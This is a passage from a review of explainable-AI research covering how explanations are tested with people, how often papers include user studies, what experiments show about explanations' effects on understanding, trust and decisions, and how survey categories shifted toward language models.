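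The study also did not compare staff who received explanations with staff who did not, so it does not show that explanations create false confidence. It does show that asking people whether they understand a robot is a poor substitute for testing them. The earlier research it cites is mixed. One study found that people's ratings of explanations rose with their measured performance, while another found that, on average, the ratings fell as performance rose.

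### Which measures are common

Several reviews have looked at how researchers test explanations with people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) sorts 97 papers by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of people and AI. *User-Centered Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Al-Ansari, Al-Thani and Al-Mansoori, 2024) examines how researchers recruited participants and collected data in 101 studies, selected from 3,414. It proposes a six-part framework for planning such studies.

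Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies in more detail. Trust was the measure that researchers used most often to capture people's feelings about a system. For people's thinking, it was how easy they found the system to understand. Researchers usually measured both with questionnaires, few of them validated:

| Subject of the questionnaire | Questionnaires | Validated, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
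| Trust in the system | 28 | 4 |
| Ease of understanding the system | 18 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |

Only 26 of the 65 studies measured how useful the explanation was or how satisfied users were with it. In the others, a high rating might reflect a pleasant interface or accurate recommendations. Testing the same system with and without explanations would also isolate their effect, even if nobody rated them.

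Trust may be prominent partly because of how the reviewers searched. Their results included only papers containing "trust", "cognitive load" or "engagement", so they could have missed studies that measured only accuracy. They also put trust and reliance under one heading because researchers use the words for similar things. As a result, readers can't tell from the heading alone whether people said they trusted a system or followed its advice.

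"Understanding" is ambiguous in the same way. Mangold and colleagues define understandability as how easy people find the system to understand, which is perceived understanding. They put people's actual picture of how the system works in a separate category, which researchers can examine by asking people to explain the system.

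## How often explanations are tested with people

Reviewers have put the share of explainable AI papers that include a test with people at anywhere from under 1% to more than half. The lowest figure comes from the review that covered by far the most papers, but its reviewers did not read most of them.

### A search of 18,254 papers

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers. Their first search found papers with "XAI" in the title or abstract, or with a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to a term like "AI" or "machine learning". After leaving out review articles, workshop papers and anything not in English, they had 18,254 papers, about a quarter of them preprints.

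The second search kept only papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase for testing with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253 remaining papers and excluded 16 as off topic, mostly because they did not present an explanation method.

| Step | Papers | Share of the first search |
|---|---|---|
| Mention explainable AI | 18,254 | 100% |
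| Also mention testing with people | 253 | 1.4% |
| Are on topic | 237 | 1.3% |
| Tested the method with people | 128 | 0.7% |

The other 109 papers mentioned people but did not test the method with them. In some, the researchers argued that their method was explainable by design. In others, they compared its explanations with labels that people had supplied earlier, or trained the system on data from people.

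A paper could be included in the final 128 even if its test with people was very weak. Thirteen papers didn't report the number of participants, and three gave only an approximate number. Some researchers tested their method on two or three experts, and many recruited college students. Some only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative full of grammatical errors. The share of papers with an informative test is therefore lower than the share with any test.

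According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, Suh had expected 30% to 40% of papers to include human validation.

### What the search could miss

The true share is 0.7% only if none of the 18,001 papers outside the 253 included a test with people. Suh and colleagues did not read those papers, and their search terms would have missed many such tests.

They printed the search string in full so that others could repeat the search. It requires "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" immediately or almost immediately before a form of "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluate", "validate", "feedback" or "interview". The list omits "study", although "user study" is a standard name for this kind of test, so the search would miss an abstract that mentions "a user study with 40 radiologists" and has no matching phrase elsewhere. It would also miss one that says only "we evaluated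 the method with users", because the words are in the wrong order, or one that mentions only "participants" or a "questionnaire".

Some papers test explanations with people but don't mention it in the abstract. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) therefore kept papers that did not explicitly mention a user study if the results suggested one, and kept doubtful cases for a full reading. That left 1,346 papers in healthcare alone, more than five times as many as Suh and colleagues found in all fields. Many of the 1,346 may have turned out to have no user study, but the reviewers could find that out only by reading them.

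The 0.7% is therefore a lower bound. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include a human test, but nothing in their method limits the error to that. The share for all 18,254 papers would be 5.6% if 5% of the unread papers included a test with people, and 20.4% if 20% did.

Reading a random sample of the unread papers would give a much narrower estimate. If reviewers read 300 and found no human tests, the share for the whole set would very likely be below 2%, and the paper's main conclusion would stand. If they found 30, the share would be around 10%.

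The 18,254 papers also include many kinds of work. An agronomist might use SHAP to find which soil measurements best predict a harvest, and mention explainable AI in the abstract without claiming that the explanations help anyone else. Suh and colleagues accept that such papers may not need testing with people. They believe these papers are a small minority but did not count them.

### Counts made by reading the papers

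Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve major AI and computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with forms of "explain", "explanation" or "interpret" in their titles. Of the 606 papers they found, 312 introduced a method for explaining a machine-learning model. Of those 312, 22% included a user study, 58% included some kind of quantitative evaluation, and 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing.

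Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of the 312 papers, involved domain experts. From 2016 to 2020, the share of papers with a user study stayed near 20%, while the share with only anecdotal evidence fell. Researchers were therefore evaluating their methods more often, but mostly without people. The reviewers did not read appendices, so they may have missed user studies described only there.

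They also proposed twelve properties by which to judge an explanation:

- **Content:** correctness (faithfulness), completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity, which concerns whether the features in the explanation make sense to people
- **Presentation:** compactness, composition and confidence
- **User:** context, coherence (plausibility) and controllability

Most researchers who evaluated their method quantitatively measured only one or two of the twelve.

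*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 117 papers on counterfactuals, of which 36 (31%) reported user studies. Many of these studies tested whether counterfactuals help people more than no explanation, which reveals little about any particular way of generating them. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it with people and only seven compared it with another method. The abstract puts the share of methods tested at 21%, apparently by dividing 25 by all 117 papers. The review also found that the share of papers with user studies was falling as the number of papers grew.

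Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg made an earlier and much smaller count in their 2017 workshop paper, *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*. They examined 23 articles on the workshop's reading list, which the organisers had compiled from suggestions. Seventeen were about explainable AI, but three of those were reviews or position papers with no method to test. Four of the other 14 (29%) used data from studies of human behaviour.

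Suh and colleagues report that none of the 23 articles included empirical testing, which is a mistake. But one of the four papers counted as tested is van Lent and colleagues' paper on the US Army training game, and its results did not cover the explanations. A stricter rule would exclude it, leaving three of 14, or 21%.

### Two counts from 2026

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 explainability papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). About 11% claimed to include a user study, with little variation between conferences. The reviewers also checked two 2025 conferences and found 19% at CVPR (computer vision) and 20% at ACL (language processing). These two figures are less certain, because the reviewers report finding 79 and 108 relevant papers, but their published percentages fit totals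 of 26 and 56.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 questions about each paper, including whether it claimed a user study. The reviewers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Since they drew the 25 at random from all 20 questions, probably only one or two concerned user studies. If the model wrongly counted 5% of the papers without a user study as having one, over 40% of the papers it counted would be errors. It could also have missed studies, so the true share may be higher or lower than 11%.

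Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project of their own that used explanation methods. Only four had run a user study to check whether the explanations were correct. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and eight had not checked them at all. The sample is small and mostly academic, but the results suggest that tests with people are also uncommon when researchers apply existing methods.

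The second count from 2026 covers recommender systems, which suggest products, films or other items. *Assessing the Quality of Data-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Petraitytė and Slotkienė, 2026) kept 13 papers from 654 search results, including one on diagnosing skin cancer and one on choosing crops. Nine of the 13 reported precision and nine reported recall, which measure whether the recommendations are right. A system can score well on both while giving useless explanations. Only three papers (23%) used any measure aimed at users, such as trust or understandability. This percentage is very rough because the sample is so small, and a measure aimed at users does not always come from a user study.

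### How the sample and the denominator change the result

| Count | Papers in the denominator | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable AI | At least 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability at three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, at twelve conferences | 22% |
| Petraitytė and Slotkienė | 13 on recommender systems | 23% with a user-oriented measure |
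| Keane and colleagues | 100 that propose a counterfactual method | 25% tested their own method |
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a reading list | 29% |

Anjomshoae and colleagues found user studies in 59% of the papers they reviewed on agents and robots, perhaps because they included only papers in which an agent deliberately communicates an explanation.

The counts by Nauta and colleagues and by Moshkovitz and colleagues are another check on the 0.7%. Their percentages correspond to about 69 and 65 papers with user studies, from periods that do not overlap. That makes about 134 papers, more than the 128 that Suh and colleagues found in all of Scopus. Some of these papers may not use the words in the Scopus search, and would then be missing from the 18,254 as well as from the 128. The comparison therefore cannot give the true share of the 18,254, but it shows that user studies are much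 more common than the count of 128 suggests.

The figures of 22% and 11% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that testing has halved since 2020. Nauta and colleagues covered nine other conferences, including CVPR and ACL, and counted only papers that introduced a method. The later set also contains many papers on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network and is often not aimed at a particular user.

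Older percentages can also mislead because they may not measure testing with people. Keane and colleagues cite Adadi and Berrada's figure of 5% as evidence that researchers neglect users. Nauta and colleagues describe the same 5% as the share of papers that evaluated an interpretable method and quantified its relevance, which researchers can do without participants. Nauta and colleagues also cite Nunes and Jannach's finding that 21% of 190 studies contained any evaluation beyond toy examples, which is close to their own figure for user studies but measures something different.

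The evidence suggests that roughly 10% to 25% of AI conference papers proposing ways to explain trained models include a user study. The share is probably higher at conferences on human-computer interaction, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out. Among all papers that mention explainable AI, the evidence shows only that at least 0.7% include a user study.

### Does every claim of explainability need a user study?

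Suh and colleagues argue that researchers should test claims about explainability with people, just as they already have to support claims about accuracy with measurements. They compare an explanation to a signal, which works only if someone receives and understands it. In many papers without a human test, researchers relied on properties such as brevity or natural language, but even a short text in the reader's own language can be confusing.

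Keane and colleagues describe studies at the University of Ulm in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one. These results contradict the intuition of many designers, who assume that the best counterfactual changes as few facts as possible.

Mainali and Weber (2023) think researchers should evaluate explanations in each application, because the performance of explanation methods varies so much between them that one successful study is not enough. On this view, evidence that LIME helps loan officers would not justify giving its explanations to radiologists.

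Suh and colleagues also point out that a pharmaceutical company would never distribute a new drug without clinical trials, even after promising results in mice. This comparison supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, because companies run clinical trials only on the compounds they hope to give to patients, not on every compound they make. Similarly, a bank should test its explanations before sending them to applicants, but a researcher with a new algorithm could reasonably begin with cheaper tests. Miller and colleagues, whose scoring rule Suh and colleagues borrowed, do not ask for human experiments in every paper. They accept tests without people, especially for methods at an early stage.

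#### Claims about the model

Some claims concern the model rather than its users, such as the claim that a heat map marks the regions a network relied on. A deletion test is better evidence for such a claim than volunteers' opinions. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the network. Volunteers might find such a map convincing simply because it outlines the right object. Nauta and colleagues also cite researchers who worry that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that better reflect the network.

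A faithful explanation can still be useless. For example, a counterfactual might tell an applicant to become younger. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of papers claimed a test of faithfulness, about five times as many as claimed a user study. A faithfulness test is enough to support a claim that an explanation describes the model, but not a claim that it will help people understand the model or make better decisions.

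The same applies to interpretable models. If the bank makes decisions using a list of five rules, the list is faithful by construction and nobody needs to test that. But this doesn't show whether applicants understand the rules. Some researchers skipped human evaluation because their model was explainable by design, and Suh and colleagues scored them as having none.

#### Tools for developers

An engineer who uses an explanation to find a real fault in a model has some evidence that the explanation is useful, without recruiting volunteers. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that are supposed to help stakeholders, but exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for scientific discovery, because experts in the subject can check the discovered principle directly.

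These exceptions are reasonable, but they should not cover every tool for developers. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse. One engineer's success with a tool they built is also weak evidence, since others may not be able to use it as well.

#### Cost

User studies take time and money, especially with experts. Online crowdworkers are easier to find, but Nauta and colleagues report criticism that crowdsourcing platforms pay poorly. They also cite the objection that small changes in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test with people.

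Suh and colleagues reply that machine-learning benchmarks also took a long time to build and contain human biases, yet researchers still use them. This answers the objection that participants are never perfectly representative, but not the one about cost. Once a benchmark exists, researchers can test new models on it cheaply, whereas each new explanation method needs new participants. If every paper had to include a user study, many researchers would probably run the cheapest one that reviewers accept, such as asking a few students whether they find the method explainable.

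Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that researchers first run experiments to find out whether an automatic measure predicts how well people do a particular task. For example, they could test whether loan officers catch more of a model's mistakes when its explanations score higher for completeness. If so, other researchers could use completeness scores to compare new methods for that task and run fewer experiments of their own. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended validating formal measures in a similar way. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not expect such measures to replace human tests entirely, and a measure that works for loan officers might not work for applicants.

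## What happened when people were given explanations

In studies with people, explanations can make a system easier to predict and often increase trust in it. But on average, people who receive AI advice with an explanation make only slightly better decisions than people who receive the advice alone.

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent review of such experiments. It covers 107 papers published between 2000 and May 2025, mostly from leading journals and conferences on information systems and human-computer interaction. The reviewers sorted the findings without pooling them, so the review shows where experiments disagree but not how large the effects are.

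### Understanding

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether simple and transparent models are easier to understand. In a series of experiments, mainly on apartment prices, about 3,800 people received estimates from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw how the model weighted those facts, while others saw only the estimate. People who saw how the two-fact model weighted its facts were better at predicting its output.

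This did not make them better at using the model. They followed its estimates no more closely than other participants did, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes. Reinhard and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that too much information can stop people from spotting a model's errors even when they can predict its output. A good score on a forward prediction test therefore doesn't show that someone would notice a bad estimate.

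The kind of explanation also matters. Reinhard and colleagues report that explanations of how a whole model works demand the most mental effort. In a 2009 study by Lim and colleagues, people understood a system better when it explained why it did something than when it explained why it didn't do something else. This is some evidence against the common view that contrastive explanations suit people best, though people may not learn the most from the explanations they prefer.

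The user studies of reward decomposition described earlier found that it helped people identify an agent's priorities. *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), a study of learning by doing, had a less encouraging result. In it, 55 people had to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant without being told its goals or rules. Twenty-two could ask a computer what it would do next and why, 22 could ask a humanoid robot the same questions, and 11 had no help. Everyone practised for 30 minutes, ran the plant for another ten and then took a test.

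The computer and the robot both used a decision tree and explained a suggestion by citing one condition from it, such as a low water level in the steam generator. Some participants were given the most important condition that the assistant had not yet mentioned, while others were given the condition that distinguished the suggestion from the action they had been about to take.

The self-taught group scored higher on the test than three of the four assisted groups, and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.013, 0.020 and 0.036). The researchers had expected people with an assistant to learn more. The self-taught group did particularly well on questions that described the state of the plant and asked for the reasons behind an action. During practice they had acted faster, tried more actions and damaged the plant more often, so they had probably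 seen more of the consequences of their actions for themselves.

The study doesn't show that the explanations did harm. No group received suggestions without explanations, so the problem may have been the suggestions themselves or the time people spent asking for them. Each assisted group also had only about 11 members. The result is still a reason to compare an explaining assistant with no assistant when the aim is to teach someone a task.

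### Trust

Many of the experiments that Reinhard and colleagues reviewed found that explanations increased trust. Some found no effect, and a few found that explanations reduced it. When a system was only moderately accurate or worse, explanations sometimes had no effect on trust or lowered it.

Two recent robot studies examined how trust relates to people's opinions of an explanation. In the first, by Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation*, 60 people watched videos of a robot talking with several actors. The robot had to work out whom each speaker was addressing. It explained itself in speech, through lights and expressions on its face, and on a large screen behind it. Participants rated each channel from 1 to 7:

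| Channel | Satisfaction | Usefulness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 5.26 | 5.04 | 2.80 |
| Face | 4.30 | 4.38 | 2.63 |
| Screen | 5.03 | 4.74 | 3.28 |

People were significantly less satisfied with the face than with the other two channels. They also trusted the robot more if they found its explanations useful. Each additional point in rated usefulness was associated with about 0.4 points more emotional trust and 0.3 points more trust in the robot's abilities. But every participant saw the same explaining robot, so the study can't show that explanations caused the trust. People who already liked the robot may have rated everything about it more generously.

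One display on the screen compared how much the speaker's face and posture had contributed to the robot's estimate. When the researchers analysed the model on recorded conversations, the two contributions were nearly always about equal, so viewers probably learned very little from this display. People rated the screen as a whole, so their ratings don't show whether they noticed this.

In the second study, *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot guided 12 people along a hallway. Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model turned data from the robot into spoken comments of at most eight words. One version mentioned only obstacles, every three seconds. Another added the planned route. The third also included the route but gave comments every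 two seconds and used a longer record of recent camera images. Each person tried all three versions and rated them from 1 to 5.

The version with the route and a comment every three seconds received the highest ratings. Its average trust rating was 3.81, compared with 3.49 for the more talkative version (p = 0.021). Because there were three versions, the researchers could compare three pairs, and each comparison added a chance that a random difference would look real. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which here multiplies each p-value by three. This raised the p-value for trust to 0.063, above the usual limit of 0.05.

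The same happened to several other results:

| Difference in ratings | p before correction | p after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, route every 3 s against route every 2 s | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Trust, same comparison | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| Sufficient detail, route against obstacles only | 0.019 | 0.058 |
| Dependability, route against obstacles only | 0.047 | 0.134 |

The difference in overall satisfaction remained significant between the two versions that included the route, but not between the best version and the obstacles-only version. The other differences could be real but too small to confirm with 12 people. Every rated walk included explanations, so the study compares ways of explaining and can't show whether explaining helps.

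Trust and satisfaction were almost perfectly correlated in this study (0.95), but people rated both in the same questionnaire after the same walk. Both visually impaired participants said the robot's definite tone made them trust it, and one said it "wasn't guessing". Yet the system sometimes announced turns that weren't there, and the same tone could make people trust those false announcements too.

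### Decisions

Many researchers have reported that people decide better with explained AI advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with these results. In the earlier studies they compared, people with explained advice usually did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone:

| Task and measure | People alone | AI alone | People with explained AI |
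|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category, accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition from photographs, accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices, average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The photographs are from Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, and the house prices from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues'. In all four rows, people would have done even better by copying the AI every time, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to agree more often would have looked like an improvement.

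#### When people and the AI are equally good

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that blind agreement would not help. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and in the third they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw explanations. These highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave short written arguments for the logic questions.

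People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. But explanations added no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Some of the explanations came from human experts, so the poor quality of automatic explanations can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

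An earlier pilot with 150 people suggests how this happens. If the software highlights only the praise at the start of a beer review, a reader may stop before reaching the complaint at the end. Highlighting words that supported each answer reduced this overreliance but did not raise overall accuracy. For the main study, the researchers designed explanations that supported both answers only when the AI was unsure. These didn't significantly improve accuracy either, though the study found signs that people agreed with the AI more appropriately.

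Reinhard and colleagues cite other studies with different results. In a 2023 study by Lee and Chew, counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance among both experts and lay people. In others, people relied on the AI too much when it gave no explanation. So explanations don't always increase overreliance, and a single experiment, even a large one, isn't enough to establish their average effect.

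#### Pooling the experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them involved classification tasks with right and wrong answers. The explanations were feature scores, counterfactuals or examples. Because the studies used different tasks, Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference:

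$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explained}}-\bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and *s* is the typical spread of individual scores within the groups. Haag used a version with a slight correction for small samples. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a value of 0.5 means an improvement of five points.

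| Comparison | Participants | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no help | about 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained against unexplained AI advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With the same spread of ten points, explained advice would raise accuracy by about five points over no help, but less than one of those points would come from the explanation itself. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explained advice would score higher than a random person without help about 64% of the time. Against someone with unexplained advice, they would score higher 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

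This small benefit depends partly on weaker studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from an unclear procedure for assigning people to groups. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero. By contrast, the benefit of AI advice over no help was at least as large in the low-risk studies as in the others.

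Haag's small average effects could mean either that people ignored the explanations or that the explanations' good and bad effects on reliance cancelled out.

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, included only nine articles. It also found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but found no effect from adding explanations to AI predictions. Haag's larger set of studies makes a small benefit from explanations more plausible but gives no reason to expect a large one.

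Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023 to compare people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse, by 0.23 on the same kind of scale (95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

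This is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' finding that people and AI did better together, because that study matched the AI's accuracy to people's. It also suggests that designers should first ask whether a person has anything to add to the AI's answer. If not, an explanation is unlikely to make the person and AI together better than the AI alone.

### Two readings of the results

The kinds of explanation tested so far may do little to improve people's decisions. They give reasons for the AI's answer, but a person deciding whether to accept the answer needs to know whether it is right, and highlighted words can support a wrong answer as easily as a right one. To overrule the AI successfully, people need knowledge that it lacks or a sign that it is unsure, which a simple confidence score can provide.

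The other reading is that researchers have tested the wrong tasks, users or explanations. Someone judging a beer review can read the review, so an explanation of the AI's verdict adds little. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heat maps over images, partly supports this view. The maps sometimes improved performance, but quite often they had no effect or made it worse. Benefits were rarer in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. An engineer looking for a model's faults may therefore learn more from a heat map than a doctor who can examine the scan directly.

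The choice of participants can also affect the result. In the guide robot study, sighted people in eye masks found comments every two seconds excessive, while the two visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. Two people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but ten of the 12 ratings came from sighted people standing in for the intended users. Reinhard and colleagues report that most experiments ran online and that many used mock-ups rather than working AI systems. Mock-ups let researchers control how often the AI is wrong, but participants have little at stake.

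Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that most explanations are still static, though interest in interactive ones is growing. Reinhard and colleagues found only two papers that combined several types of explanation to increase their effect. Changing the type alone may not help, since Haag found no significant difference between feature scores, counterfactuals and examples. He suggests that an explanation works better when its form fits the task, but few of the studies examined this.

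The second reading is hard to refute because its supporters can always blame a disappointing result on the set-up, but Haag's data provide a partial test. If explanations worked well in some of the settings researchers have tried and badly in others, the results should vary a lot. They varied moderately, but most of the variation came from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the average was still only 0.10, and only about 15% of the remaining variation was more than chance would produce. So there is little sign that the average hides a large group of successful designs. The five exceptions may deserve a closer look, and the data don't cover designs that nobody has tried.

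The first reading is therefore better supported for people who make classification decisions with AI advice. That support does not extend to every use of explanations, because participants in these experiments were in the position of the bank's loan officer, not the refused applicant, who wants to know what to change or whether to contest the decision.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative to the usual approach, in which AI recommends an answer and then justifies it. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the person considers the possible answers, and the software provides evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any. A loan officer who thinks an applicant will repay would see the evidence for and against that judgement.

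One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence:

$$\text{woe}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not }h)}$$

Here *h* is the hypothesis and *e* is a piece of evidence. The result is positive if the evidence is more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of customers who repaid had held the same job for five years, compared with 30% of those who defaulted. A steady job then has a weight of log 2, or +0.69. If 5% of those who repaid and 20% of those who defaulted had three missed payments on record, the missed payments have a weight of log 0.25, or −1.39.

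If the two facts are independent within each group, the weights can be added. The total is −0.69, so together the facts halve the odds of repayment. The officer sees both weights and can discount the missed payments if, for instance, the applicant was in hospital at the time.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared giving people evidence for and against hypotheses with giving them ordinary recommendations or explanations without a recommendation. People given the evidence made more accurate decisions than the other two groups and relied less on the AI. They showed slightly more underreliance than people given recommendations, missing more of the AI's good advice. They also used the evidence in a markedly different way from how people used the other two kinds of support.

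This is the most direct support so far for the view that researchers had been testing the wrong kind of explanation. It is also consistent with the beer review study, where highlighting words for both answers reduced overreliance, although people still saw the AI's verdict. However, the design itself partly explains the lower reliance, because people can't copy a recommendation they don't receive. Miller also helped run the test, and a result from a single team needs independent replication.

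*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the method to images. The weights apply to visual concepts a person can recognise, and a demonstration program shows the evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer. A dermatologist could dispute whether one of those concepts is present, which is harder to do with a bare diagnosis.

Miller doesn't expect evaluative AI to replace other kinds of explanation. It would still need models that make predictions, and existing methods such as feature scores could supply some of the evidence. He also thinks recommendations may remain the best choice for decisions at scale. A bank that handles thousands of applications a day could not have an officer weigh the evidence for each one, though it might for applicants close to the threshold.

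## How the categories shifted from classifiers to language models and agents

The bank's model turns forty facts into one number, and researchers designed most explanation methods for models like it. A language model writes whole paragraphs, and an agent built on one may take dozens of steps, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Newer surveys have therefore changed their main categories, though some of the old ones still apply.

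### From the method to the audience

The influential surveys of 2018 to 2020 sorted methods mainly by technical properties such as scope and access. Another 2018 survey, by Gilpin and colleagues, covered deep learning and, according to Paterakis and colleagues, had three groups: explanations of how a network processes data, explanations of what its parts represent, and networks that produce explanations themselves.

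From about 2019, more researchers began by asking who needs an explanation and why. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues included the audience in their definition of explainability, and Liao and colleagues grouped users' needs for explanation by the questions they ask. In 2023, Dwivedi and colleagues distinguished understanding a model from explaining it, and discussed the people involved in each phase.

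Surveys continued to classify explanations by their technical properties after they began to consider the audience. In 2022, for example, Minh and colleagues still divided the field into work done before modelling, interpretable models and explanations added after modelling. The dates are approximate because they come from well-known surveys, not a count of all surveys.

### Surveys of language models

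A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An explanation could therefore cover a single token, a whole answer or the model's general behaviour.

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classifies explanations mainly by how people adapt the model to a task. In the fine-tuning paradigm, developers take a general language model and train it further on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. These models typically have up to a billion parameters. In the prompting paradigm, users describe the task in words, and the model needs no further training.

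For fine-tuned models, Zhao and colleagues keep the division between local and global explanations. Many of the local methods are familiar, including LIME and SHAP. Global methods include probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's internal activity.

Prompting changes the explanations more. According to the summary of the survey in *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models* (2024), the aim is to prompt models to explain their decisions, just as people prompt them to do tasks. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) lists other things the survey says to explain about assistants such as ChatGPT: what fine-tuning contributed, why the model invents facts and how uncertain it is.

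The division between fine-tuning and prompting is a poor way to sort models because, as Zhao and colleagues describe, developers fine-tune an assistant before anyone prompts it. It is more useful as a reminder that explaining a label differs from explaining a free-form reply.

Zhao and colleagues warn that older methods such as SHAP and gradient methods can also require too much computation when a model has billions of parameters. They describe a model that became more confident in its answer after researchers shortened the question until it made no sense. A method that measures a word's importance by how much confidence falls when the word is removed would not work well on such a model.

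Another survey, *From Understanding to Utilization* (2024), covers much of the same research but first divides it into local and global analysis. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, begins with what has changed for users. People steer generative systems with prompts and often revise the results, so they need to know how to get a different output. The systems also write fluent false statements, so people need help checking them. Schneider's requirements for an explanation therefore include support for verification and interaction, as well as security and cost.

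A user who asks for a summary of a medical article, for example, might want to see the passage in the article that supports each sentence. This would help them check the summary, though it would not show how the network produced it.

Schneider's categories also cover where an explanation comes from, such as the prompt, the training data or the model's own account of itself. He points out that a chatbot may include more than a model. If a separate program runs a web search and inserts the results into the prompt, an explanation of the model alone would leave out part of what caused the answer.

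Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, combine the older approaches. They take four axes from a framework by Mumuni and colleagues: scope, timing, access, and "opacity and explainability at scale". The fourth describes a difficulty that all the methods share, so it doesn't sort them. They then match explanations to developers, regulators, experts and end users, and assess whether each explanation is understandable, useful and faithful. For example, a patient might get a diagnosis explained in plain language, while the doctor also gets counterfactuals for a later audit.

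### Mechanistic interpretability

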